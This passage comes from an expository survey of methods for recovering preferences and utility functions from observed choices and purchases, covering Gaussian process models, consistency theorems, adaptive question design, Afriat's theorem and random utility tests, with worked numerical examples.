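The squared exponential assumes that utility is extremely smooth, with no jumps or corners, and equally smooth everywhere. Real utility can break both assumptions. Suppose a doctor has told someone to keep their room at 18°C or above, so their utility jumps by 2 at 18°C and is flat on either side. The analyst learns from unlimited choices that 19°C is better than 17°C by exactly 2, and must then estimate the difference in utility between 17°C and 17.9°C, which is actually zero.

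The true value is zero. With the same prior as before, the model's estimate is 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 1.27. More choices between 17°C and 19°C wouldn't change that estimate.

A rougher covariance function gives a wider interval. For example, exp(−|x − x′|/4) gives the same correlation at a distance of two degrees but allows utility to have corners everywhere. The estimate is still 0.90, but the interval now runs from −0.07 to 1.87 and includes the true value. However, if the utility function really is smooth, the analyst needs more observed choices to estimate it precisely.

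Analysts often pick the length-scale that makes the observed choices most probable and then treat it as known. When there are few observed choices, this understates the uncertainty, since a wide range of length-scales may fit about equally well. When options have several features, each feature can have its own length-scale, and a very long one means the feature hardly affects utility.

### When the data show only the selected option

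Many data sets record what someone picked from a menu but not how they ranked the rest. Benavoli and Azzimonti analyse one in which travellers between Montreal and Toronto chose a train, plane, bus or car. They turn a choice of the car into three comparisons, in which the car is preferred to the train, the plane and the bus. Their model predicted 84% of held-out choices correctly with a linear utility function and 90% with a more flexible squared exponential kernel.

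Treating the three comparisons as independent is questionable, though, because they share whatever made the car attractive that day. Counting them separately can make the posterior too narrow. It also gives choice probabilities that don't add up to 1. If all four options had equal utility, each would win three independent comparisons with probability 1/8, for a total of 1/2.

Benavoli and Azzimonti ran a simulation in which each temperature kept the same noisy value through 80 comparisons. A model that assumed new noise in each comparison got the shape of the utility function wrong and understated the uncertainty. For choices from menus, one can avoid this problem by putting the Gaussian process utilities into the multinomial logit, which gives the selected option a single probability.

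People sometimes select more than one option. If someone picks two cupcakes out of three, they may be indifferent between the two, or one may taste better while the other is softer. Benavoli and Azzimonti model the second case with several utility functions, each with its own Gaussian process prior. In their model, a person rejects a cupcake only if another beats it on every utility. They recovered both utility functions well from 200 simulated choices. When the simulated person instead picked whatever was best on at least one utility, the same model recovered the wrong functions, so the analyst needs to know which rule people follow.

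### Guarantees without a prior

All of these posteriors depend on a noise distribution and a covariance function. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, ask what an analyst can guarantee without either. Their method picks, from a class of permitted preferences, the one that contradicts the fewest choices. They prove that this estimate converges to the true preference as the number of choices grows, under three main conditions:

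- **Sampling.** The analyst draws the options in each question independently at random, from a distribution that reaches every part of the option space. The chance of drawing a pair between which the person is indifferent is zero.
- **Errors.** Whenever the person strictly prefers one option, they choose it with a probability above one half. This probability can vary from pair to pair in any way, and the analyst doesn't need to know it.
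- **Preferences.** The permitted class is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its members, and every preference in it is locally strict. If x is at least as good as y, there must be options arbitrarily close to x and y for which the preference is strict.

Suppose a person follows their true preference 70% of the time. The true preference then contradicts 30% of their choices on average. A rival ranking that reverses a tenth of the pairs contradicts 70% of the choices on those pairs and 30% of the rest, or 34% overall. With enough data, the true preference will contradict fewer choices than the rival. The analyst doesn't have to repeat any question, because the method uses choices from similar pairs.

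The condition on errors defines a person's true preference as the one they follow more than half the time. In the earlier example, someone takes a long-shot gamble 40% of the time, so this method would give the sure payment as their preferred option, even though the gamble has the higher mean utility. The theorem therefore doesn't solve the problem that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues raised.

Local strictness rules out preferences such as indifference between everything, which no choice could contradict. The need for a closed class is less obvious. Chambers and colleagues give an example in which options are numbers from 0 to 1 and the person prefers larger ones. Suppose every question has used numbers of at least 0.01. A utility function that falls from 1 at 0 to 0 at 0.01, then climbs back to 1, fits every error-free choice but makes 0 tie with 1 as the best option. If later questions use smaller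 numbers, moving the dip closer to 0 recreates the problem. Limits on how steeply utility can rise or fall rule out such functions, and the covariance function plays a similar role in the Bayesian model.

The number of choices required depends on how rich the class is and how hard its members are to tell apart. If no preferences in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers to arbitrarily many questions, the required number grows at most in proportion to

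(1/r²) × ln(1/δ)

where δ is the acceptable probability of missing the desired accuracy. The gap r is the smallest difference in agreement with the choices between a true preference and a rival that is too far from it. In the example, the gap is 4 percentage points. If the person followed their preference only 55% of the time, it would be 1 point, and the bound would be 16 times as large.

### From preferences to utilities

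Recovering the preference doesn't automatically recover a utility function. Suppose the estimated preference is exactly right at every sample size, and the analyst represents it by u, then u/2, then u/3 and so on as the sample grows. Each function represents the same preference, but the sequence converges to zero, a constant function that represents indifference between all alternatives. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, show that utilities can converge to a constant even if the analyst fixes their overall size, because adding a constant can keep the size fixed while the differences shrink.

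Their solution is to measure utility in units of the options themselves. If someone is indifferent between 4 coffees with 9 teas and 6 of each, the first bundle has a utility of 6. They prove that the utility function that agrees with the most choices converges to the true one in either of two settings. In the first, there is a common limit on how steeply utility can change. In the second, preferences don't change when all quantities grow in proportion. With n choices, the error is at most

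C × (K√(V/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n))^(1/D)

with probability at least 1 − δ. V measures the richness of the class, and C and K are constants that don't depend on n. D is the number of goods in the first setting and twice that number in the second. For two goods, halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many choices in the first setting and 256 times as many in the second. The true error may fall faster than this, but the bound gives little comfort to someone with 30 choices.

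This theorem needs stronger assumptions than the one about preferences. The sampling distribution must give every region of the option space at least some fixed fraction of the probability that a uniform distribution would. People must also choose the option they prefer with a probability that exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin, however similar the options are. The logit and probit models violate this second assumption because their choice probabilities approach one half as the utilities get closer, but the theorem about preferences allows them.

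For lotteries over money, an analyst facing logit noise can avoid this problem by recovering the preferences first and then deriving the certainty equivalents from them. Chambers and colleagues prove that if the estimated preferences converge, so do the certainty equivalents, as long as people always prefer more money to less.

### Choosing the next question

Random questions suit these theorems but can waste people's time. With a posterior, the analyst can instead look for the question whose answer should teach them the most. The usual measure is the expected information gain:

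information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer given the utilities

Entropy measures uncertainty. For an answer with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. Part of this uncertainty comes from noise and would remain even if the analyst knew the utilities.

After the ten choices between 20°C and 16°C, the analyst could ask the same question again or offer 20°C against 24°C:

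| Next question | Predicted probability of choosing 20°C | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy given the utilities | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C or 16°C | 77% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| 20°C or 24°C | 58% | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

The new question should provide nearly six times as much information. Picking the question with the least predictable answer wouldn't always work, however. A choice between 20°C and 20.1°C is practically a coin toss, with an entropy of 1 bit, but nearly all of that entropy is noise, so the information gain is only about 0.001 bits.

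Information gain gives equal weight to everything about the utility function, but a landlord who can set the thermostat only to 16°C or 20°C has no use for information about 24°C. Payró and Piermont (2024), in *Modeling the Modeler*, propose a more general rule for choices without noise. The analyst assigns a value to each conclusion a question might establish and picks the question with the highest expected value. Payró and Piermont show that this rule follows from a few principles, such as that more information is never worse and that two questions with the same possible conclusions are equally good. Reducing entropy and testing a single hypothesis are both special cases.

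Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, tested information gain on simulated surveys. They wanted to estimate the share of a population that would choose each of seven options. Each of the 100 questions offered two to seven of the options, giving 120 possible menus, and respondents chose according to Luce's rule. Respondents could decline to answer, so Fukuda and Inoue tried multiplying the information gain by the estimated probability of a reply.

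| How the next menu was chosen | Final squared error |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.0130 |
| Highest information gain | 0.0152 |
| Highest information gain × probability of a reply, all menus checked | 0.0119 |
| The same, with 80 of the 120 menus checked | 0.0117 |

Plain information gain did worse than random questions, probably because it favoured informative menus that people tended to skip. Allowing for missing replies reduced the error by about 10% compared with random questions, a modest difference for which Fukuda and Inoue give no margins of error. Checking fewer menus gave a slightly lower error, but this is probably chance, because it can't find a better question by the same criterion. The simulated respondents obeyed Luce's rule exactly. With real people, when some options are similar, as with two bicycles and a pony, combining answers from different menus could introduce errors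 that this test can't detect.

Choosing questions based on earlier answers doesn't bias the posterior if the model is right, because the choice depends only on answers the analyst already has and so adds nothing to the likelihood. But if the model is wrong, the analyst may never ask the question that would reveal the mistake. In the example with the jump at 18°C, the smooth model gives a high probability that 17.9°C is better than 17°C, so the expected information gain from asking about that pair is only about 0.01 bits. Mixing in some random questions can reveal such errors, and those questions on their own still meet the sampling condition for recovering the preference.

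## Inferring preferences from purchases at changing prices

Shoppers choose how much of each good to buy, and prices limit the combinations, or bundles, they can afford. Each purchase is a choice from an infinite menu of bundles, and the same menu rarely comes up twice, so the analyst can't count how often one person chooses x over y. But a single purchase reveals a lot, because the shopper passed up every other affordable bundle.

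Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018), in *Revealed Price Preference*, give an example of a shopper who buys produce and pizza on two trips:

| | Price of produce | Price of pizza | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other trip's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | $1 | $1 | 3 produce, 1 pizza | $4 | $5 |
| Second trip | $2 | $1 | 1 produce, 4 pizzas | $6 | $7 |

If the shopper had only $4 to spend on the first trip and $6 on the second, the bundle they didn't buy was too expensive each time, so these purchases don't reveal which bundle they prefer.

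Now suppose the shopper had bought 1 produce and 3 pizzas on the first trip and 3 produce and no pizza on the second. The totals are still $4 and $6, but the second bundle would have cost $3 on the first trip, and the first would have cost $5 on the second. The shopper passed up the cheaper bundle each time, which no one with a fixed ranking who prefers more to less would do.

### Afriat's theorem

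The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including longer ones. Suppose a chain of purchases leads from bundle x to bundle y, where the shopper could have afforded each bundle in the chain when they bought the one before it. The axiom then requires that x was not strictly cheaper than y when the shopper bought y.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that this is all that utility maximisation implies for a finite list of purchases. If the purchases satisfy the axiom, some increasing utility function makes every one of them the best affordable choice, and if they violate it, none does. An equivalent test looks for a utility v_t for the bundle bought on each trip t, and a positive number λ_t for the value of an extra dollar on that trip, such that for every pair of trips t and s

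v_t − v_s ≥ λ_t × (cost of bundle t − cost of bundle s, both at trip t's prices)

For the purchases in the table, the two inequalities are v₁ − v₂ ≥ −λ₁ and v₂ − v₁ ≥ −λ₂. If both λ's are 1, v₁ − v₂ can be anything from −1 to 1, so either bundle could be better. For the contradictory purchases, the inequalities are v₁ − v₂ ≥ λ₁ and v₂ − v₁ ≥ λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≥ λ₁ + λ₂, which is impossible when both λ's are positive.

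Afriat's inequalities come from the fact that a concave function, one with diminishing returns, never rises above its tangent. Whenever Afriat's theorem guarantees a utility function that fits the purchases, it therefore guarantees a concave one, so purchases from ordinary budgets can never show that assuming concavity was a mistake.

### A violation from a recording error

A small reporting error can make consistent purchases appear to violate the axiom. Suppose that when produce and pizza each cost $1, a household buys 40 units of each for $80. Later, when produce costs $2 and pizza still costs $1, it buys 42 units of produce and 40 of pizza for $124. These purchases are consistent, because the second bundle would have cost $82 at the old prices, more than the household spent then. But if the household reports 37 units of pizza instead of 40, the second bundle seems to cost only $79 at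 the old prices. At the new prices, it seems to cost $121, while the first bundle costs $120. The recorded purchases violate the axiom because each bundle appears to have been chosen when the other cost less.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious a violation is. It is the largest fraction of each budget that we can treat as available without finding a contradiction. Here it is 120/121, so supposing that the household wasted less than 1% of its money is enough to explain the violation. Ley and Steel (1994) built a Bayesian model of demand on Hal Varian's generalisation of this index and applied it to annual consumption in the United States. They concluded that the data were quite informative. However, aggregate data can hide much variation between households.

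### Testing a population of shoppers

Many household surveys interview different people each year, so the analyst can't check any one household's choices for contradictions. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2018) tests whether the purchases could have come from a population of utility maximisers whose preferences differ by any amount.

Suppose everyone spends $12 a year on the two goods. In year one produce costs $1 and pizza $2, and in year two the prices are reversed. The two budgets cross at 4 units of each good. Someone who buys fewer than 4 units of produce in year one, when it is cheap, could afford the same bundle in year two with money to spare. If they then bought more than 4 units of produce in year two, they would contradict themselves. That leaves three possible types of household:

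| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce bought in year one | Under 4 | Over 4 | Over 4 |
| Produce bought in year two | Under 4 | Over 4 | Under 4 |

How far under or over 4 they go doesn't matter for the test, because all bundles on the same stretch of a budget reveal the same preferences. Kitamura and Stoye call these stretches patches. The condition for any number of budgets is

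Aν = π, with ν ≥ 0

Here π lists the share of households that choose each patch. Each column of A describes one consistent type, with a 1 for each patch that type chooses and a 0 for the others. The unknown ν lists the share of each type. These shares must not be negative, but we don't need to require that they add up to one, because the shares in π already do for each budget.

If 30% of households buy under 4 units of produce in year one and 50% buy over 4 in year two, types 1 and 2 have shares of 30% and 50%, which leaves 20% for type 3, and the condition holds. If 60% bought under 4 units in year one, type 3 would need a share of −10%, so no population of utility maximisers could have produced the data. Three budgets that all cross one another can produce 12 patches and 64 combinations of choices, of which only 25 are consistent. Comparing the budgets two at a time would miss some of the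 cycles.

Survey estimates of π contain sampling error, so the test finds the ν that brings Aν closest to the estimates and measures the remaining distance. It then simulates how large that distance would be by chance if the model were true. A naive simulation rejects the model too often when several restrictions are nearly binding, so Kitamura and Stoye adjust it to treat those restrictions as binding.

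They applied the test to the UK Family Expenditure Survey for 1975 to 1999, using 26,341 observations of households with a car and at least one child. They analysed seven or eight years at a time and divided spending into three to five categories, such as food and services. The largest version of the test had 336,467 consistent types. In most periods the estimated shares didn't satisfy the condition exactly, but none of the violations was statistically significant (the lowest p-value was 0.13).

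Many of the small violations probably came from budgets that were nearly the same. In the two-year example, two shares must add up to at most one. When prices hardly change, the true sum is often just below one, and because each share is estimated separately, the estimated sum can easily exceed one. For one pair of years in the late 1980s and early 1990s, the estimated sum was 1.006.

Some of the tests also placed very few restrictions on the data, because rising spending moved the budgets outwards and many of them never crossed. For 1993 to 1999, with three categories of goods, only one pair of the seven budgets crossed. That left nine patches and three types, so the test consisted of a single inequality like the one for produce and pizza.

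The test assumes that the mix of preferences stayed the same within each period and that everyone had the same amount to spend. Households in a survey spend different amounts, so Kitamura and Stoye first estimated what households would buy at each year's median spending. They used household income to correct for the possibility that people who spend more also have different tastes.

The size of A is a practical limit because the number of types grows very quickly. One remedy is to start with a few types and add others only if needed to fit the data. Turansick avoids listing the types by treating the Block–Marschak sums as the unknowns and checking whether any valid set of non-negative sums would reproduce the observed choices.

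### Allowing for errors in quantities or prices

A panel survey follows the same households over time, so the analyst can apply Afriat's inequalities to each household, but recording errors then matter more. In *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2017) require the true quantities and prices to satisfy the inequalities, and treat the recorded values as the true values plus an error. The analyst must restrict the errors in some way, because otherwise some set of errors could always account for every violation.

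For survey data, the test assumes that errors in total spending average zero across households. People may overstate what they spend on food, say, as long as they understate other spending by the same amount on average. Studies in Denmark and Sweden that compared surveys with official records support this assumption. Because the assumption is about averages, the test can show whether a population is consistent with the theory, but not whether a particular household is.

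Their first data set covers 185 single people and 2,004 couples in Spain, with four quarters of spending on 17 categories of goods. They tested a stricter theory than Afriat's, in which people also plan over time and discount the future at a constant rate. This restricts how the value of an extra dollar can change between quarters. When they ignored measurement error, 84.3% of the singles and 89.8% of the couples violated the theory. But in a simulation where everyone obeyed the theory, the same test wrongly rejected it for 79.4% of them, so the high violation rates are weak evidence against the theory.

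Once measurement error was allowed for, the data were compatible with the theory for singles (p = 0.17) but not for couples (p below 10⁻¹²). Aguiar and Kashaev suggest that couples look inconsistent because two people who differ in patience are deciding jointly, and a model of such couples did fit their data. But the sample had eleven times as many couples as singles, so the test was also much more likely to detect a violation among couples.

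Their second data set comes from an experiment by David Ahn and colleagues, in which 154 people each divided money between three risky assets on 50 different budgets. Only 13% of them satisfied the generalised axiom. Aguiar and Kashaev tried two explanations for the violations:

| Assumed source of error | Test statistic | Value needed to reject at 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People misread prices, but are right on average | 17.9 | 179.6 | Utility maximisation not rejected |
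| People's hands slip when they select a bundle, but the slips average zero | 299.1 | 179.6 | Utility maximisation rejected |

So the test's result depends on where the analyst assumes the error lies. Aguiar and Kashaev conclude that people probably misread the prices, which the experiment displayed as a graph. The only evidence for this is indirect and comes from another experiment, in which people had to locate points on a similar graph. The statistic of 17.9 is also so low that errors in prices might account for almost any behaviour in this experiment.

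### A posterior for linear utilities

None of these methods estimates which preferences are more probable. Birge, Li and Sun, in *Learning from Stochastically Revealed Preference* (2022), do so for a simple kind of buyer, who gets utility

u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + … + u_n x_n

from n products and can buy any fraction x_i of each, up to one unit. Such a buyer starts with the product that gives the most utility per dollar and works down the list until the money runs out. Since the unit of utility is arbitrary, only the direction of the list (u₁, …, u_n) matters.

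In the first model, each buyer's direction u varies around a common direction μ, with a density proportional to exp(κμ·u). The larger κ is, the more alike the buyers are. The prior on μ and κ is uniform. A purchase narrows u to the region of directions that would have led to that purchase, and the likelihood of the purchase is the probability of that region. These probabilities have no convenient formula, so the sampler has to estimate them by simulation at every step.

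Birge and colleagues prove that after T purchases, the posterior puts an expected probability of at least 1 − 3/T on values of μ and κ that predict purchases well. More precisely, the predicted distribution of purchases is within

max(8, 8K) × n × ln T / √T

of the true one, where K is the largest value of κ the prior allows and distance is roughly how far one would have to move the predicted bundles, on average, to match the real ones. This is reassuring about the long run but not much use in practice. With ten products and K = 10, two bundles can never be more than about 3.2 apart, and the bound doesn't fall below that until there are about 18 million purchases.

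The guarantee also applies only to purchases, not to the preferences behind them. The posterior converges to the true μ and κ only if no other values would lead to the same purchases from the budgets in the data. If every buyer faced the same budget, many different values might lead to the same purchases.

In Birge and colleagues' second model, each buyer follows one shared, fixed direction with probability 1 − δ and otherwise may behave in any way. The method looks for the direction consistent with the most purchases, much like choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. It returns a single estimate rather than a posterior. They prove that, for large samples and continuously varying prices and budgets, the probability that this estimate is consistent with a new purchase is at least 1 − δ minus terms that shrink slightly more slowly than 1/T^(1/4), where T is the number of observed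 purchases.

They tested both methods on simulated buyers. With up to five products, accuracy was at least 94.8%, and with ten it was between 87.1% and 98.8%. With 25 products it dropped to between 55.7% and 68.5%. They attribute the drop to the approximate algorithms, but suspect that the problem also gets harder with more products.

### A prior on increasing, concave utility functions

Linear utility is a strong assumption because it makes a buyer's second slice of pizza as good as the first. A Gaussian process would be more flexible, but a standard one also gives some probability to utility functions in which more is worse. *On Bayesian analysis and computation for functions with monotonicity and curvature restrictions* (McCausland, 2008) puts a prior directly on utility functions that never decrease and are concave.

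The model represents utility as a weighted sum of terms, each a product of powers of the logarithms of quantities. A small constant is added to each quantity before taking the logarithm so that zero is allowed. With enough terms, the sum can approximate any smooth function of the permitted kind. The number of terms is unknown and has its own prior.

Under the restrictions, the slope with respect to each good must not be negative at any bundle, and the curvature must not be positive in any direction. Slopes and curvatures are weighted sums with the same weights, so each requirement is a linear inequality in the weights. These inequalities define a cone, so adding two permitted sets of weights, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another permitted set. The prior gives zero probability to weights outside the cone.

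McCausland found that spreading the prior evenly over the permitted weights, once the overall size of utility is fixed, makes strong assumptions about tastes. For example, one person might take the subway and buy 10 gallons of petrol a month, while another with the same income drives to work and buys 100. The amount of other goods they would give up for an extra gallon could plausibly differ by a factor of ten. Under the even prior, a factor of ten is more than three standard deviations with two goods and about 4.5 with three.

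An even prior puts little probability on utility functions in which one good matters far more than the other, because there are fewer ways to build an increasing, concave function of this kind, and these functions occupy narrow corners of the cone. McCausland puts extra weight near the edges, then simulates from the prior to check whether the tastes it implies are believable. His sampler includes special moves into and out of the corners.

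To model noise, he assumes that the consumer chooses among the bundles that use up the budget, picking each bundle x with probability proportional to e^{u(x)}. This is a multinomial logit model with bundles as the options.

McCausland applied the model to an experiment in which 55 undergraduates chose packages of chips and juice from 11 budgets. Nineteen of them violated the generalised axiom of revealed preference, so a model without noise would give their choices zero probability. On average, his model gave a student's 11 choices a log probability of −12.49, compared with −16.31 for picking at random, so the choices were typically about 45 times as probable under his model.

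One student always spent everything on the more expensive good, and those choices were about a million times less probable under the model than under random picking. Another always bought the cheaper good, and equal amounts of both when the prices were the same. That is rational for someone who finds chips and juice interchangeable, but the choices were still about 170 times less probable under the model than under random picking, because few utility functions in the prior produce such abrupt switches when prices change.

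### When there are only a few budgets

McCausland counted 12,096,000 possible sequences of choices from the 11 budgets for chips and juice, and only 0.9% of them satisfy the axiom. Someone choosing at random would almost certainly fail the test, so it is informative that 36 of the 55 students passed. But the test may still miss people who are only slightly inconsistent.

Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, work out how many purchases it takes to detect a departure from rationality of a given size. They assume that budgets are drawn at random and that there is a known limit on how quickly demand can change with prices and income. With enough purchases, every demand function that fits them must then be close to the true function on average. If the true function is far from rational, no rational function will fit, and the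 shopper will fail the test. Gauthier and colleagues stress that the result is mainly theoretical, since the limit on how quickly demand changes is hard to know.

A range for what people would buy at new prices may be more useful than knowing that the data pass a consistency test. To find this range, Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, add the new budget to the old ones, list the consistent types again, and find the mixtures of types that match the observed shares. The range runs from the smallest to the largest average demand among those mixtures. It is calculated with linear programming and is the tightest possible without further assumptions.

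Suppose we have only the year-one data from the produce and pizza example and want to predict the average number of units of produce that households buy in year two. In year one, 30% of households bought under 4 units. Those households must buy at most 4 units in year two, while the rest could buy up to 6, the most that $12 can buy. The average could be as high as 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.4, or as low as zero. Without any data, the range would be 0 to 6.

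An analyst who instead assumes that every household spends a fixed share of its budget on produce gets a precise answer from the same data. If the average household bought 5 units of produce for $5 in year one, it will spend $5 again in year two and get 2.5 units.

| Method | Conclusion from year one alone |
|---|---|
| Test of utility maximisation | The data can't fail |
| Bounds for year two | An average of 0 to 5.4 units |
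| Posterior with fixed spending shares, many households | An average of almost exactly 2.5 units |

The posterior's precision is justified if the assumption about spending shares is right, but nothing in the data supports that assumption. McCausland's more flexible prior would give a wider posterior, but the posterior's shape inside the bounds would still come from the prior, as it did with the suburban commuters.

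Bounds on welfare can be much tighter than bounds on demand. In the example at the start of the section, the shopper's second bundle cost $6 but would have cost $5 at the first trip's prices. Deb and colleagues infer that the shopper was better off with the first trip's prices, since they could have bought the same food and had a dollar left for something else. This inference works even though the purchases don't reveal which bundle the shopper prefers, but it requires that the shopper's wealth and the prices of other goods haven't changed much between trips.

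Deb and colleagues applied this idea to household surveys from Canada and the UK, without restricting how preferences differ between households. They estimated bounds on the percentage of households that a price change made better or worse off, and these bounds were almost always less than ten percentage points wide.
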